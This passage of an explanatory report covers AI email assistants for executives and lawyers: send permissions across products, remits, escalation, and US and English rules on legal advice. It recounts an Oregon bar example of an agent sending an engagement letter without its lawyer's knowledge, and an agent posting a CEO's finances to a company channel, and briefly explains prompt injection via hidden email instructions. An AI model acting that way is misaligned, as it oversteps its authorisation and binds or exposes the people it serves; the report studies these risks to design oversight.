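# AI assistants for executive and legal email: what they may answer and what they must pass to a professional

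## What does an AI assistant do in a professional's mailbox?

An AI email assistant is a program with access to a person's mailbox that can read, sort, draft or send messages. It runs on a large language model, a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can summarise a thread or write a reply from a one-line instruction. Older mail programs filtered spam and suggested replies of a few words. An assistant in 2026 can search years of correspondence, write a full reply and, if someone has set it up to, send it while the mailbox's owner is in a meeting.

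Executives and lawyers risk more by email than most people, whose worst mistake is usually an embarrassing message. Two lines from an executive or lawyer can concede a claim, commit a company to a price or count as legal advice. Any organisation that connects an AI assistant to their mail therefore has to decide which messages the assistant may answer alone and which it must pass to a person with the knowledge and authority to decide.

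In FTI Consulting's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026), 87% of general counsel (the heads of companies' legal departments) report that their teams use generative AI, up from 44% in 2025 and 20% in 2023. The research took place in the summer and September of 2025 and consisted of 30 interviews and a separate survey of 224 chief lawyers. FTI Consulting does not state which group the 87% describes; if it was the interviews, 87% is 26 people. Its partner in the study, Relativity, sells AI software to lawyers. The most common uses were summarising, which 83% used or were trying out, finding contract clauses (63%) and transcription (53%). Answering email is not on the list, so the study does not show how many legal teams let an assistant write to outsiders.

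### Read, sort, draft, send

Suppose a supplier writes to a manufacturer's general counsel that parts will arrive two weeks late, and asks for confirmation by Friday that the new date is fine and that no late-delivery charge will apply. The supplier is also asking the company to give up money it may be entitled to under the contract, though the message looks like scheduling.

With permission only to read, the assistant produces a summary. A bad summary might mention a supplier's proposed delivery date but leave out the accompanying charge, though the damage stays inside the company until someone acts on the summary. Reading also exposes the assistant to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* gives the example of a hidden instruction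 that makes an assistant pass the user's mail to an external service. An assistant that can send email could do this by forwarding the messages, while one that can only read has few ways to do it.

An assistant that can sort mail can also hide a message by misfiling it. If it files an email with a Friday deadline under "Logistics", the deadline may pass before anyone looks there. Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft builds into Outlook, can archive, delete, move and flag mail on a typed command. It requires confirmation only when a command affects more than five emails, so a single message can be archived by mistake without a prompt. Sorting mistakes are also harder to catch than drafting mistakes, because a user can see a bad draft on the screen but may not notice an email that went into the wrong folder.

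In a draft-only setting, the assistant can write replies but only a human can send them. Suppose the assistant drafts, "That works for us, thanks for letting us know." The reply has no effect until it is sent, and whether it is sent depends on how closely the general counsel reads it, when it may be the fourteenth draft of the morning.

Autonomous sending means sending a message that no human has approved individually. If the assistant has permission to do this, the same sentence reaches the supplier, who now has a written confirmation from the company's most senior lawyer and may already have told the factory. If the company corrects it an hour later, the two sides will argue about whether the first answer counts.

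Mail systems separate these levels differently. Google offers developers separate permissions for reading Gmail, editing labels and sending, but its permission to manage drafts also covers sending, and it offers none for drafts alone. A firm that wants an assistant to draft emails in Gmail but not send them therefore relies on the assistant's own settings. Outlook separates drafting from sending. Microsoft's *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission lets an application create, change and delete messages but not send them. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* also lists sending as a separate permission, which an administrator can leave out of the request if they disable every action that needs it.

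### Which assistants can send without asking

The ability to send email spread through mainstream AI assistants during 2026. In March, Vargas (2026), writing for Microsoft, announced that Outlook's Copilot was shifting from single tasks to "agentic" work, in which the software carries out several steps from one instruction. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a June test in which ChatGPT sent a message after the reviewer checked the text and clicked "Allow". Anthropic's Claude became able to send from Gmail in August, as 9to5Google reported. In September, Google (2026) added a "Reply to email" step to Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated sequences called flows.

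By default, Claude asks for approval before sending each message, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Claude can also send "without asking you first", as 9to5Google described, but this is optional. The other makers' documentation, chiefly Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork (its assistant for longer tasks) and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, describes similar behavior.

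| Assistant | Normal behaviour before sending | When a message can leave without individual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | Shows a preview and waits for approval | After the user picks "Don't ask again", until that conversation ends |
| Claude with Gmail (Anthropic) | Asks for approval | When a user has allowed it; on Team and Enterprise plans the account's owners decide whether members may |
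| ChatGPT with Gmail or Outlook (OpenAI) | Usually shows an approval card, depending on settings | When a personal account offers "Always allow" and the user picks it; members of managed workspaces do not get this as a lasting choice |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | Asks for confirmation, by design | Google warns that a scheduled task may complete an unintended action while the user is offline |
| Workspace Studio flows (Google) | Runs the reply step as part of the flow | When the administrator's policy does not require approval |

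So most of them can, once someone changes a setting or builds a flow. Microsoft says Cowork's approval step guarantees that nothing irreversible happens without explicit human consent. That is too strong, because after a user picks "Don't ask again", the consent covers a type of action. A general counsel who picks it while accepting a lunch invitation may also have waived the preview of the reply to the supplier.

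An organisation's administrators can also let Claude search and summarise email but block it from sending any, and individual users cannot override the block. Copilot Cowork runs mostly on Claude models, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, but its approval rules differ from those of Anthropic's own product, so a firm can learn little about what an assistant may send from knowing which model it uses.

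The makers of these assistants advise against using them unsupervised for serious work. Microsoft says it did not intend Cowork for legal filings that bypass approval. Google still calls Gemini Spark experimental and tells users to avoid scheduling tasks they find sensitive. Anthropic's 2026 deployment guide, *Claude for the legal industry*, recommends starting with standard, document-heavy work and keeping strong human review on anything novel or high-stakes.

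### The remit

A single on-off setting for sending is too coarse, because the same assistant might safely confirm a lunch but badly mishandle the supplier. A remit is more precise. It is the set of actions, subjects, recipients and matters that someone has authorised an assistant to handle. The action is one of the four levels. The subject is what the message is about, such as a meeting time or a contract term. The recipient is whoever will read the reply, and "Thursday works" means different things to a colleague, an opposing lawyer and a journalist. A matter, in lawyers' usage, is one case, deal or piece of work for a client.

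A reply must fall within the assistant's remit on all four dimensions: action, recipient, subject and matter. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant may send scheduling messages to suppliers on any matter except pending disputes. A reply to the supplier's email would be within the remit on action and recipient but not on subject, because the supplier asks about the charge as well as the date. If the company is already in dispute with this supplier, the reply would also be outside the remit on matter, and even a friendly line about the new date should be left to a lawyer.

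Current products give good control over which actions an assistant may take, but much less over recipients, matters and subjects. Google's administrators can require approval for a flow that may share data outside the organisation, which roughly limits recipients. OpenAI lets some Enterprise customers keep ChatGPT away from Outlook messages that carry chosen sensitivity labels (tags such as "confidential"). This can keep the assistant out of a matter, provided that somebody has labelled the mail. Restricting the subject is harder because the rule usually has to go into written instructions that the model interprets, and Microsoft warns that Cowork might misread ambiguous or overly broad instructions.

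One legal product does define its scope partly by subject. Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* describes a "front door" for colleagues' legal questions. The legal department supplies approved guidance and a list of who covers what, routine questions get an immediate answer, and the rest go to the right lawyer. This is slightly at odds with Anthropic's deployment guide, in which lawyers review and approve outputs before they go any further. Skipping that review is easier to defend in this narrower role, because the questions come from colleagues and the answers come from guidance the department has already approved.

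### How an assistant differs from a secretary or a junior lawyer

Professionals have long let other people handle their mail. A secretary arranges meetings and acknowledges letters in the executive's name. A paralegal, who is not a lawyer, gathers documents and prepares drafts for a lawyer to check. A junior lawyer is licensed to advise, though a senior lawyer normally approves anything important. All three gain authority as the senior person sees more of their work, and lawyers have a professional duty to supervise that work.

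Some of what an AI assistant does is a secretary's job. Topedia's *Agentic Outlook Calendar capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes how Copilot can now handle routine meeting decisions in the background under rules the user has set. But software works faster than a secretary and handles more messages, so it can repeat a mistake across every matching message in the mailbox within hours, whereas a secretary who misunderstands an instruction sends a few wrong letters before somebody notices.

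AI assistants also differ from human staff in what they can access. A paralegal typically sees the files of the matters at hand, whereas Microsoft gives Cowork the same access as its user. For a general counsel, that may include files on the merger, the internal investigation and the chief executive's employment contract. An executive's secretary may have the same access, but cannot search all of it in seconds to answer one email. Access to other people's mailboxes still varies by product. In August 2026, Microsoft said Copilot Chat could not yet send from shared or delegated mailboxes, the usual arrangement between an executive and a secretary. ChatGPT's Outlook app can send from such a mailbox or on its behalf, if the employer's settings allow it.

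An assistant also lacks, at least in part, the knowledge a secretary builds up over ten years. Cowork's memory lasts for one conversation, so a warning on Monday about a supplier has no effect on Tuesday unless someone writes it into the standing instructions. An assistant has no licence, job or savings to lose, so a person or an organisation has to take responsibility for its mistakes.

### Who takes over

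Escalation means stopping work on a message and passing it to a human qualified and authorised to decide. Five kinds of people usually receive escalated mail, and their powers differ.

| Person | Position | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising lawyer | The lawyer in a firm who is responsible for a matter and for the juniors and staff working on it | What advice goes to the client, and in what words |
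| In-house counsel | A lawyer whom the company employs | Everyday legal questions, within limits that the general counsel sets |
| General counsel | The head of the legal department | The company's legal position, and when to hire outside lawyers |
| Outside counsel | A lawyer at a firm that the company hires | What to advise and how to run a case; the client still decides whether to settle |
| Senior executive | For example the chief executive or finance director | Prices, concessions and how much legal risk to accept |

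The supplier's email needs both in-house counsel and an executive. Counsel can work out whether the contract allows the charge and what the company would give up by agreeing to it. An executive should decide whether the charge is worth more than the supplier's goodwill.

In a talk transcribed in Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026), Elliot Katz said that some law firms require at least one partner to approve AI work before it goes to a client. The firms are customers of his company, Mixus, which sells email-based agents. A participant objected that overloaded reviewers rubber-stamp what they receive. Katz answered that recording who approved each output puts the same pressure on reviewers as signing off an associate's work does today. His answer is fair about responsibility, but the record doesn't show whether the partner read the document.

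Four more terms concern escalation. An escalation trigger is a feature of a message, such as coming from a regulator, that requires escalation no matter how confident the assistant is. An escalation threshold is the minimum probability of being right that the assistant should have before it acts instead of escalating. The threshold is useful only if the assistant has good calibration, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. While the human decides, the assistant may send a holding reply, a short message that confirms receipt without conceding, promising or advising anything. It can say "Thank you, your message has reached us" but not "We will answer by Friday", which is a promise.

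### The legal vocabulary

Whether the supplier could hold the manufacturer to an unapproved "that works for us" may depend on apparent authority. This is the power to bind a principal (the person or company represented) when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the principal granted that power. If the disagreement looks likely to reach court, the company issues a legal hold, an instruction to preserve documents because it expects litigation or an investigation. After that, an assistant that deletes old threads to tidy the mailbox could be destroying evidence.

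Three separate protections cover what lawyers know and write. Confidentiality is a lawyer's professional duty not to reveal information about a client's matter without permission. Attorney-client privilege is the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of evidence if they were confidential and made to obtain legal advice. Work product is material that lawyers or their clients prepare for litigation, and courts largely protect it from disclosure to the other side.

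Legal advice applies the law to a particular person's situation. Explaining what a late-delivery clause is counts as general legal information, while telling the manufacturer that it can still charge this supplier is advice. The unauthorised practice of law is when someone or something without a licence does work that the law reserves for licensed lawyers.

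## What do the rules for lawyers let an assistant write?

A lawyer's AI assistant may draft almost any email, but it may not give legal advice, negotiate for a client or write to a court on its own. Much of a lawyer's everyday correspondence involves none of these, and bar associations have given less guidance on how much of it an assistant may send unreviewed.

In the United States, each state regulates its own lawyers, usually through its highest court. Most states base their rules on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA), a national professional body, so in almost every state rule 1.1 covers competence and rule 5.3 covers the supervision of staff who are not lawyers. State bars explain these rules in guidance and ethics opinions, and most of what they have written about AI is advisory. A lawyer whose assistant does more than the rules allow would normally be disciplined for breaking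 the competence or supervision rule, not for ignoring the guidance.

### One email, two replies

Suppose a former tenant writes to a California law firm on 10 July: "I moved out on 1 June. My landlord still has my $2,400 deposit and is offering me $900 to settle. Should I take it?"

The assistant could reply, "California landlords generally have 21 days after a tenant leaves to return the deposit or send an itemised list of deductions. The state's courts publish a free guide to small claims." That is legal information, and the firm could send it to any tenant who asked. The assistant could also reply, "Your landlord missed the deadline, so turn down the $900 and claim the full $2,400." This is legal advice, because it applies the rule to the tenant's own dates and recommends a decision. It may also be wrong, since the tenant may have left owing a month's rent, or the landlord may have posted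 the list to an old address.

An informational reply also carries some risk. The tenant can easily count the 21 days, so a reply that picks out the one rule that decides the case comes close to deciding it. Language models make this harder to control because they tailor their answers to the details they are given. An assistant instructed to be helpful will tend to do the count for the tenant. A firm that wants to send only information would do better to have the assistant choose from approved paragraphs than to tell it to avoid giving advice.

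Fraser (2026), in *California SB 574*, traces the California courts' definition of the practice of law to a 1922 case. That case covered legal advice and the preparation of contracts that secure legal rights, whether or not a court was involved. Clerical help with documents falls outside the definition, and impersonal instructions on filling in a form may too. The definition has included software that made customised suggestions about certain court filings. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), for example, a federal appeals court applied California law to a website that prepared bankruptcy papers and chose legal exemptions for its users, and found that the business behind the site had practised law without a licence.

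The distinction matters even when the assistant works for a lawyer, because the lawyer's licence does not cover the software. The Oregon State Bar warns in *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) that a chatbot that tries to give legal advice could implicate its lawyer in unauthorised practice. The theory, for which it cites a 2024 opinion from the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations, is that the lawyer may be helping the programmer to practise without a licence. This seems strained if a lawyer has read and approved the reply, since the advice is then the lawyer's own, but it is more persuasive if the assistant sent the advice before the lawyer saw it.

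### What California forbids

ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is the starting point. It concluded that lawyers cannot leave it to AI tools alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims, and that the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. At the time, most lawyers who used AI typed in a question and read the answer, so nothing reached a client unless a person sent it.

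By August 2025 that assumption was no longer safe, and the Supreme Court of California (2025) directed the State Bar to consider guidance on agentic tools, which can work with little or no human intervention. The State Bar of California's board approved the resulting *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in May 2026. It is the most detailed state guidance so far on what an agent may do in a lawyer's name.

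Under the guidance, a lawyer must not let an agentic system do any of the following "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review":

- make substantive legal determinations;
- communicate legal advice;
- prepare and file pleadings (the formal documents that set out each side's case);
- otherwise act in a representative capacity.

The ban on legal determinations applies even when an assistant doesn't write to anyone. An assistant that concludes that the tenant's landlord missed the deadline has made a legal determination, even if it uses the conclusion only to sort the email. It has arguably also made one if it labels a message "no legal issue" and archives it.

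Representative capacity means acting for someone else. When the manufacturer's general counsel tells the supplier "that works for us", she is giving up a possible late-delivery charge on behalf of a client, the company. An assistant that sends those words unreviewed does the same, even though the message contains no law. It is less clear whether agreeing a time for a call with the supplier's lawyer also counts. On a broad reading of the term, almost any email a lawyer sends about a client's matter is a representative act.

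The State Bar does not define "meaningful" or say in general whether a lawyer must review a message before it is sent. One passage makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", which, taken literally, includes a reply such as "Thursday at three is fine". But the State Bar also requires more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous, and it tells lawyers to learn when an agent may act without prompting. Neither instruction would be much needed if a lawyer approved every message. The guidance probably means that review should be proportionate to what the message does, though advice has to be reviewed before it is sent, because a correction is of little use to a tenant who has already turned down the $900.

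The State Bar's guidance is clearer about courts. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let an AI system autonomously file documents, communicate with the court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf. The guidance makes no exception for trivial messages, so an email asking a clerk for a hearing date also needs a lawyer's approval. This limit is easy to enforce, at least where the mail system can block addresses.

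Several smaller duties also affect a mailbox assistant. Lawyers must reassess a system periodically, because a model update can change its behaviour. They must follow any client instructions that restrict AI. They must also make sure the client understands who is providing the legal advice. This is awkward when an assistant writes under the lawyer's signature, because the client will assume the lawyer wrote the email. A separate limit on sending client information outside the firm without human review applies to many messages that contain no advice.

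### Oregon's unrequested engagement letter

California's guidance mostly lists prohibitions, whereas an Oregon State Bar opinion works through an example of how an agent might break the rules while doing exactly what its lawyer asked. The bar's governors approved the opinion in February 2026. It concerns chatbots that law firms use for marketing and for collecting details from potential clients.

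In the example, a lawyer gives an AI system the goal of taking a person on as a client. The system splits the work among several agents. One gathers the person's details, another drafts an engagement letter (the document in which a lawyer agrees to act), and a third enters the information into the firm's records. An agent then decides that sending the letter would advance the goal, and sends it without telling the lawyer.

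The recipient now has a letter from a law firm agreeing to take the case. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the lawyer may have acquired a client by accident. If so, the lawyer must represent that client competently and diligently and keep them informed. Even if the person is not a client, what they told the chatbot may prevent the firm from acting for the other side.

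The agent had no instructions about sending anything, and sending the letter was a sensible step towards its goal. The same could happen in an ordinary mailbox, where an assistant told to "get this supplier's contract signed this week" has a reason to accept terms. Listing the actions an assistant may take protects against this better than only stating a goal.

Oregon's guidance is less strict than California's. The Oregon bar considers it "prudent" to have a lawyer approve a chatbot's autonomous actions, such as drafting and sending an email. This is advice, so a lawyer who skipped the approval would not automatically have broken a rule. For live conversations, the bar instead suggests automatically notifying a lawyer who can promptly review what the chatbot wrote, work out whether a lawyer-client relationship has formed and correct any mistakes. Trained staff may do that first check.

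So Oregon tolerates review after a reply is sent in a chat window, where visitors expect an answer in seconds, but recommends approval before an agent acts on its own. Prior approval suits email better, because few people who write to a law firm expect a reply within ten seconds, and a short wait does little harm.

### What other states add

The older opinions contain less about agents, but they help explain when a lawyer's approval is adequate. Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) holds that lawyers cannot cede their judgment, or responsibility for their work, to AI tools. In one of its invented cases, a senior partner called Anne only glances at an AI-assisted court motion before filing it, and the motion turns out to contain fabricated citations. The association lists several faults, including that Anne delegated professional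 judgment to the AI. She had looked at the motion and filed it herself, so on this view it is not enough for a person to click "send" if they have barely read the message.

A draft-only setting may therefore not satisfy the rules by itself. In another of Washington's cases, a lawyer called Lola stops checking a tool's work carefully because it has usually been right. The association mainly criticises Lola for not telling the client about the AI, but a lawyer who approves drafts all morning could become complacent in the same way.

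Washington also recommends that intake chatbots carry disclaimers until a lawyer-client relationship has been expressly formed. A disclaimer would only partly help with Oregon's engagement letter, because a footer reading "this message does not create a lawyer-client relationship" is hard to reconcile with a letter that offers to create one.

Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) takes the most conservative view of what has changed. It mentions agentic AI and tools that respond to client inquiries, but maintains that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts existing ones in a new setting. That is right, because the duties of competence and supervision were already broad enough to cover an assistant that sends bad advice. But they don't settle whether a lawyer should read all of an assistant's 200 daily replies or a sample of ten.

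*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed opinion that would prohibit AI agents from taking depositions (sworn interviews of witnesses before trial), negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The opinion also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program. In one example, which is close to a mailbox assistant, a lawyer asks an AI to manage a calendar, and the AI assigns agents to review the lawyer's emails and notify the people it proposes to invite. The Florida Bar warns that each of those tasks carries its own risks.

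Florida's proposed ban on negotiating claims would be stricter than California's guidance, which allows representative acts under meaningful supervision. An ethics committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

### California's unfinished rules

California has also been trying to write AI into its binding rules. In the spring of 2026, a State Bar committee proposed changes to six rules, including a new comment on competence. According to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. This would have been drastic for email, because lawyers would have had to verify even a reply that sets the time of a client's meeting.

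After the consultation closed on 4 May, the committee approved a different text on 12 June. Under the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer must exercise professional judgment about all aspects of using AI, including its inputs and outputs. The explicit duty to verify now applies to legal authorities, such as cases and statutes, that the lawyer cites to a court, a client or anyone else. If an assistant's email to a client mentioned a court decision, the lawyer would therefore have to check that the decision exists and that the citation is accurate. A meeting time in the email would need only as much checking as the lawyer's professional judgment suggests.

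The second consultation ended on 6 August, but the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the AI amendments as open for comment again until 12 January 2027. The proposed comments to the rules are not in force, and the California Supreme Court, which issues the rules, would still have to approve them.

Stephens (2026), who works for the legal-technology company Steno, argues in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that the whole approach does not suit agents. Stephens notes that the court asked for guidance on agentic AI, but the draft rules never mention the term. An agent may take dozens of steps to produce one document. If the lawyer checks only the document, an error in an early step may go unnoticed, but if the lawyer retraces every step, the agent has saved no time. Stephens also asks who the supervising lawyer is when a system runs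 overnight.

The July column partly criticizes the "review, verify" wording, which the committee had dropped three weeks earlier. Its complaint about hidden steps still holds, for email as well as long documents. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply telling the supplier that the contract allows a two-week delay. The sentence is short and easy to review, but the assistant may have taken it from last year's contract, and a lawyer who reads only the draft will not notice. A practical answer is for the assistant to show which document it relied on, so that the lawyer can check that step without repeating all the others.

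The problem is smaller for email than Stephens suggests it is for legal work in general, because most emails depend on only a few facts and take a lawyer seconds to read. In a personal mailbox, the natural supervisor is the owner. The choice is harder for a shared inbox, such as a firm's general enquiries address, so the firm should name a supervisor before it switches the assistant on.

The California legislature has also passed Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. California Courts' *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026) quotes its rule that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. The guidance allows an agent to do legal work under meaningful supervision, but this clause contains no exception for supervised work. Before the bill passed, Fraser worried that it could therefore rule out having AI draft advice or client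 emails at all, because courts have never settled what the practice of law includes.

That reading depends heavily on the word "delegate". The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law as stopping lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", which leaves room for a draft that a lawyer reviews. The law firm Holland & Knight reads it similarly. According to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026), the firm considers it reasonable to let AI assist with correspondence while the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgment behind it. Farella Braun + Martel, in *SB 574 Advances*, also doubts that the clause will bring the major change that some commentators expect.

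The narrower reading is more plausible, partly because the same law requires lawyers to verify and correct AI output, which would make little sense if they could not use AI for legal work. No court has ruled on the question yet. On either reading, an assistant that sends the tenant legal advice without a lawyer's review would break the law, and one that proposes a meeting time would not. The readings differ over drafts, and the risk arises when a lawyer approves them without really reading them, because that starts to look like handing the work over entirely.

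This may also affect firms outside California. Stephens argues that firms with offices in several states will find it easier to set up their tools to follow the strictest state's rules than to keep a separate version for California.

### When there is no lawyer behind the assistant

All these rules bind lawyers, including general counsel. The Washington State Bar Association confirms that the duty to supervise applies in companies' legal departments as well as in law firms. If a sales director connects an assistant to a mailbox and no lawyer is involved, neither the bar's guidance nor Senate Bill 574 applies, but the company must still follow the law on unauthorised practice and its contract with the AI provider.

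The law on unauthorised practice restricts ordinary business email less than one might expect. Violating it is a crime in California, but it mainly applies to people who provide legal services to others. A company handling its own affairs is generally not providing a legal service to anyone. A sales director needs no licence to agree a delivery date or negotiate a late-delivery charge, so an assistant that does the same for the company is probably not practising law. It may still be making an expensive mistake, which is a question of authority and liability.

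The danger comes when the assistant tells other people about their own rights. If a customer asks for a refund after 45 days, "Our policy allows returns within 30 days" is information about the company, but "You have no claim under state consumer law" is a legal conclusion about the customer's position, made by the business that would have to pay. Employees' questions about leave, dismissal and injuries at work carry the same risk. After *Reynoso*, a company would be unwise to rely on the argument that the software gave the advice, because the court held the business that ran the software responsible.

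AI providers also set their own limits. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy treats legal guidance as a high-risk use. It requires a qualified professional to review the output before it reaches a consumer, and disclosure that AI helped produce it. Anthropic clarified in 2025 that these requirements apply to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. The policy would therefore require a professional to review advice to the tenant, but not the manufacturer's reply to its supplier.

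These policies are hard to enforce. A provider can suspend an account for breaking them, but it seldom knows what a company's assistant wrote to a particular customer. The wording is also broad: "appropriate involvement" could mean that a lawyer approves each reply or that one wrote the standard answers a year ago. A company can comply with its provider's policy and still be practising law without a licence, because a court will not apply the provider's definition of legal advice.

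### England and Wales

In English law, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and appearing in court. General legal advice is not on the list, so an unlicensed English business could email a tenant advice about a deposit without committing the offence American lawyers call the unauthorised practice of law. It might still have to pay damages if the advice were negligent. Solicitors who use an assistant must still follow their regulator's rules, whether or not the work is reserved.

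For English lawyers, the harder question has been how much reserved work they can delegate. *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* began as a claim for unpaid legal fees, handled by an employee without a practising certificate. In September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff may support a solicitor in litigation but may not conduct it, even under supervision. The ruling alarmed firms that had long relied on such staff. The Court of Appeal reversed it in 2026, holding that unauthorised staff may do the work on behalf of an authorised lawyer who supervises them properly and keeps responsibility for it.

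The case was about people, so it doesn't settle whether a solicitor may delegate litigation to software in the same way. Still, the Court of Appeal's approach would be easier to extend to an assistant than the High Court's, because it depends on whether the lawyer really supervises the work, not on who or what does it.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors' firms, announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, a firm built around AI that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm's system can prepare court documents and write to debtors, and a cautious American firm would reserve some of that correspondence for a lawyer. The approval came with safeguards: the client must approve each step before the system takes it, named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and it cannot propose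 case law, where invented citations are a particular risk.

Garfield's client approves each step, whereas California expects a lawyer to review the work. A business owner can confirm that a customer owes £3,000, probably better than a solicitor could, but is much less likely to notice that a letter misstates the law. Client approval suits a narrow service in which most claims raise the same few legal points. It would suit a general counsel's mailbox much less well, because emails there could be about almost anything.

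## Which emails can an assistant answer without approval?

An assistant can reasonably answer an email alone when a mistake in the reply would do little harm and be easy to fix. A reply should pass six tests before it goes out without a person's approval:

- It commits no one to anything more than turning up to a meeting.
- It gives no advice.
- It reveals nothing confidential, including the existence of a client, a dispute or a deal.
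- It rests on an approved source, such as a published policy or a paragraph that a lawyer has cleared.
- It goes only to a known recipient, at an address the organisation has dealt with before.
- Someone can correct it cheaply, usually with a second email.

If any test fails, the assistant should hold the reply for a person. Published guidance supports some of these tests better than others, and combining them into one checklist is an inference.

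### Where the tests come from

The tests on commitments, advice and confidentiality have the firmest basis, at least for lawyers, because they follow from the State Bar of California's guidance, which calls for human review before an agent gives advice, acts for a client or sends client information outside the firm. The guidance also warns that a poorly configured agent could disclose confidential information across matters. A sales director has no such rule but has the same practical reasons to avoid accidental concessions and leaks.

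Anthropic's *legal-response*, a set of instructions for drafting answers to common legal enquiries, deals with commitments more directly. An assistant that follows it stops if a reply could create a binding commitment or waive a right. The approved-source test also draws on these instructions, in which each template records its approver and the date of its last review. The instructions are product design, so a lawyer who ignored them would not be breaking a professional rule.

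The test of easy correction adapts the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency. IMDA contrasts rescheduling a meeting, which an agent can easily correct, with emailing outsiders. It also lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that could require human approval. Applied strictly, that would stop an assistant from sending any email without approval. A looser test is whether a second email would fix the mistake. For example, an email correcting the day of a meeting is enough if it arrives before anyone has booked a flight.

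The known-recipient test is an inference, and one accident shows why it is needed. In *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, Heaton (2026) retells how Shane Mac, a software company's chief executive, set up an AI agent to report on his personal bank accounts. Mac told it to report only to him, in a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". Although nobody had attacked the agent, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in a company channel called "Exec-team". An email assistant that chooses recipients by name could similarly confuse two people called Sarah Chen, so it should match the exact address and never add anyone to a thread.

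### Five kinds of everyday email

| Kind of email | The assistant could send | A person should handle |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | "Tuesday at 10 works for the introductory call." | A date that affects a contract, a court case or a legal time limit |
| Acknowledgement | "Thank you, your message has reached us." | Receipt of a formal notice, complaint or subpoena |
| Standard document | The current insurance certificate, to an existing customer | A statement that the company complies with a regulation |
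| Status question | "We received your invoice on 3 November." | "Legal is still looking at your invoice." |
| Approved template | Fixed wording, with a name and reference number filled in | A template whose blanks include a deadline or a reason for refusal |

Scheduling is the easiest case. *How Much Legal Work Can You Automate?*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, puts booking consultations and sending reminders in its lowest-risk group. But it puts client emails in a group that a lawyer must check first, and clients often arrange meetings by email and tend to ask about other things in the same message. If the tenant writes, "Tuesday is fine, and should I cash the $900 cheque before then?", the assistant should leave the whole message to a lawyer. If it confirmed Tuesday and ignored the cheque, the tenant could think the firm had seen the question and had no concerns.

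A law firm may also have to be stricter than other businesses about who receives a scheduling email. The time of a client's appointment is arguably client information, so a cautious California firm would have a person approve even an email that only confirms the time. Its assistant could still confirm a photocopier engineer's visit without approval.

An assistant can safely send an acknowledgement without approval if it only confirms receipt and makes no commitments. Anthropic's sample acknowledgement for a data request (in which someone asks to see, correct or delete the information a company holds about them) includes the line "We will respond substantively by", followed by a date. This commits the company to little extra if the law already sets the deadline, but if the assistant miscounts, the company has put the wrong date in writing. Under Anthropic's instructions, a user reviews the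 draft before it is sent, so the date isn't a problem there. A firm that uses the template to send replies automatically should delete the line.

Some standard documents are riskier to send than others. An insurance certificate states facts the insurer has already put in writing, so the main risk is sending last year's. A blank non-disclosure agreement carries more risk because, if it arrives ready to sign, the other side may sign it and argue that the company has agreed to it. Under Anthropic's instructions, the assistant escalates requests for these agreements when the other party is a competitor or the context suggests a merger.

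IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, uses an AI agent for its own IT support. The agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, including status inquiries and password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The employee who raised the ticket can keep objecting until the problem is fixed. Mistakes in email to outsiders are less likely to be caught, because a supplier who gets a wrong answer may act on it. The assistant should therefore report only what a record contains, and only to someone entitled to know it. For example, telling a supplier that "legal" has its invoice reveals that the company may be about to dispute it.

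With templates, a lawyer approves the wording once instead of approving every message. The assistant can still fill in a blank incorrectly or choose the wrong template, such as a reply about returns when the customer asked about an injury.

### Messages that only look routine

Suppose the manufacturer has bought a packaging machine and may cancel the purchase until 30 November if the machine fails its final test. On 24 November the seller writes, "Our engineer is ill. Could we move the test from the 28th to 5 December?" The calendar is free that day, so the assistant accepts, and the test will now take place after the right to cancel has expired.

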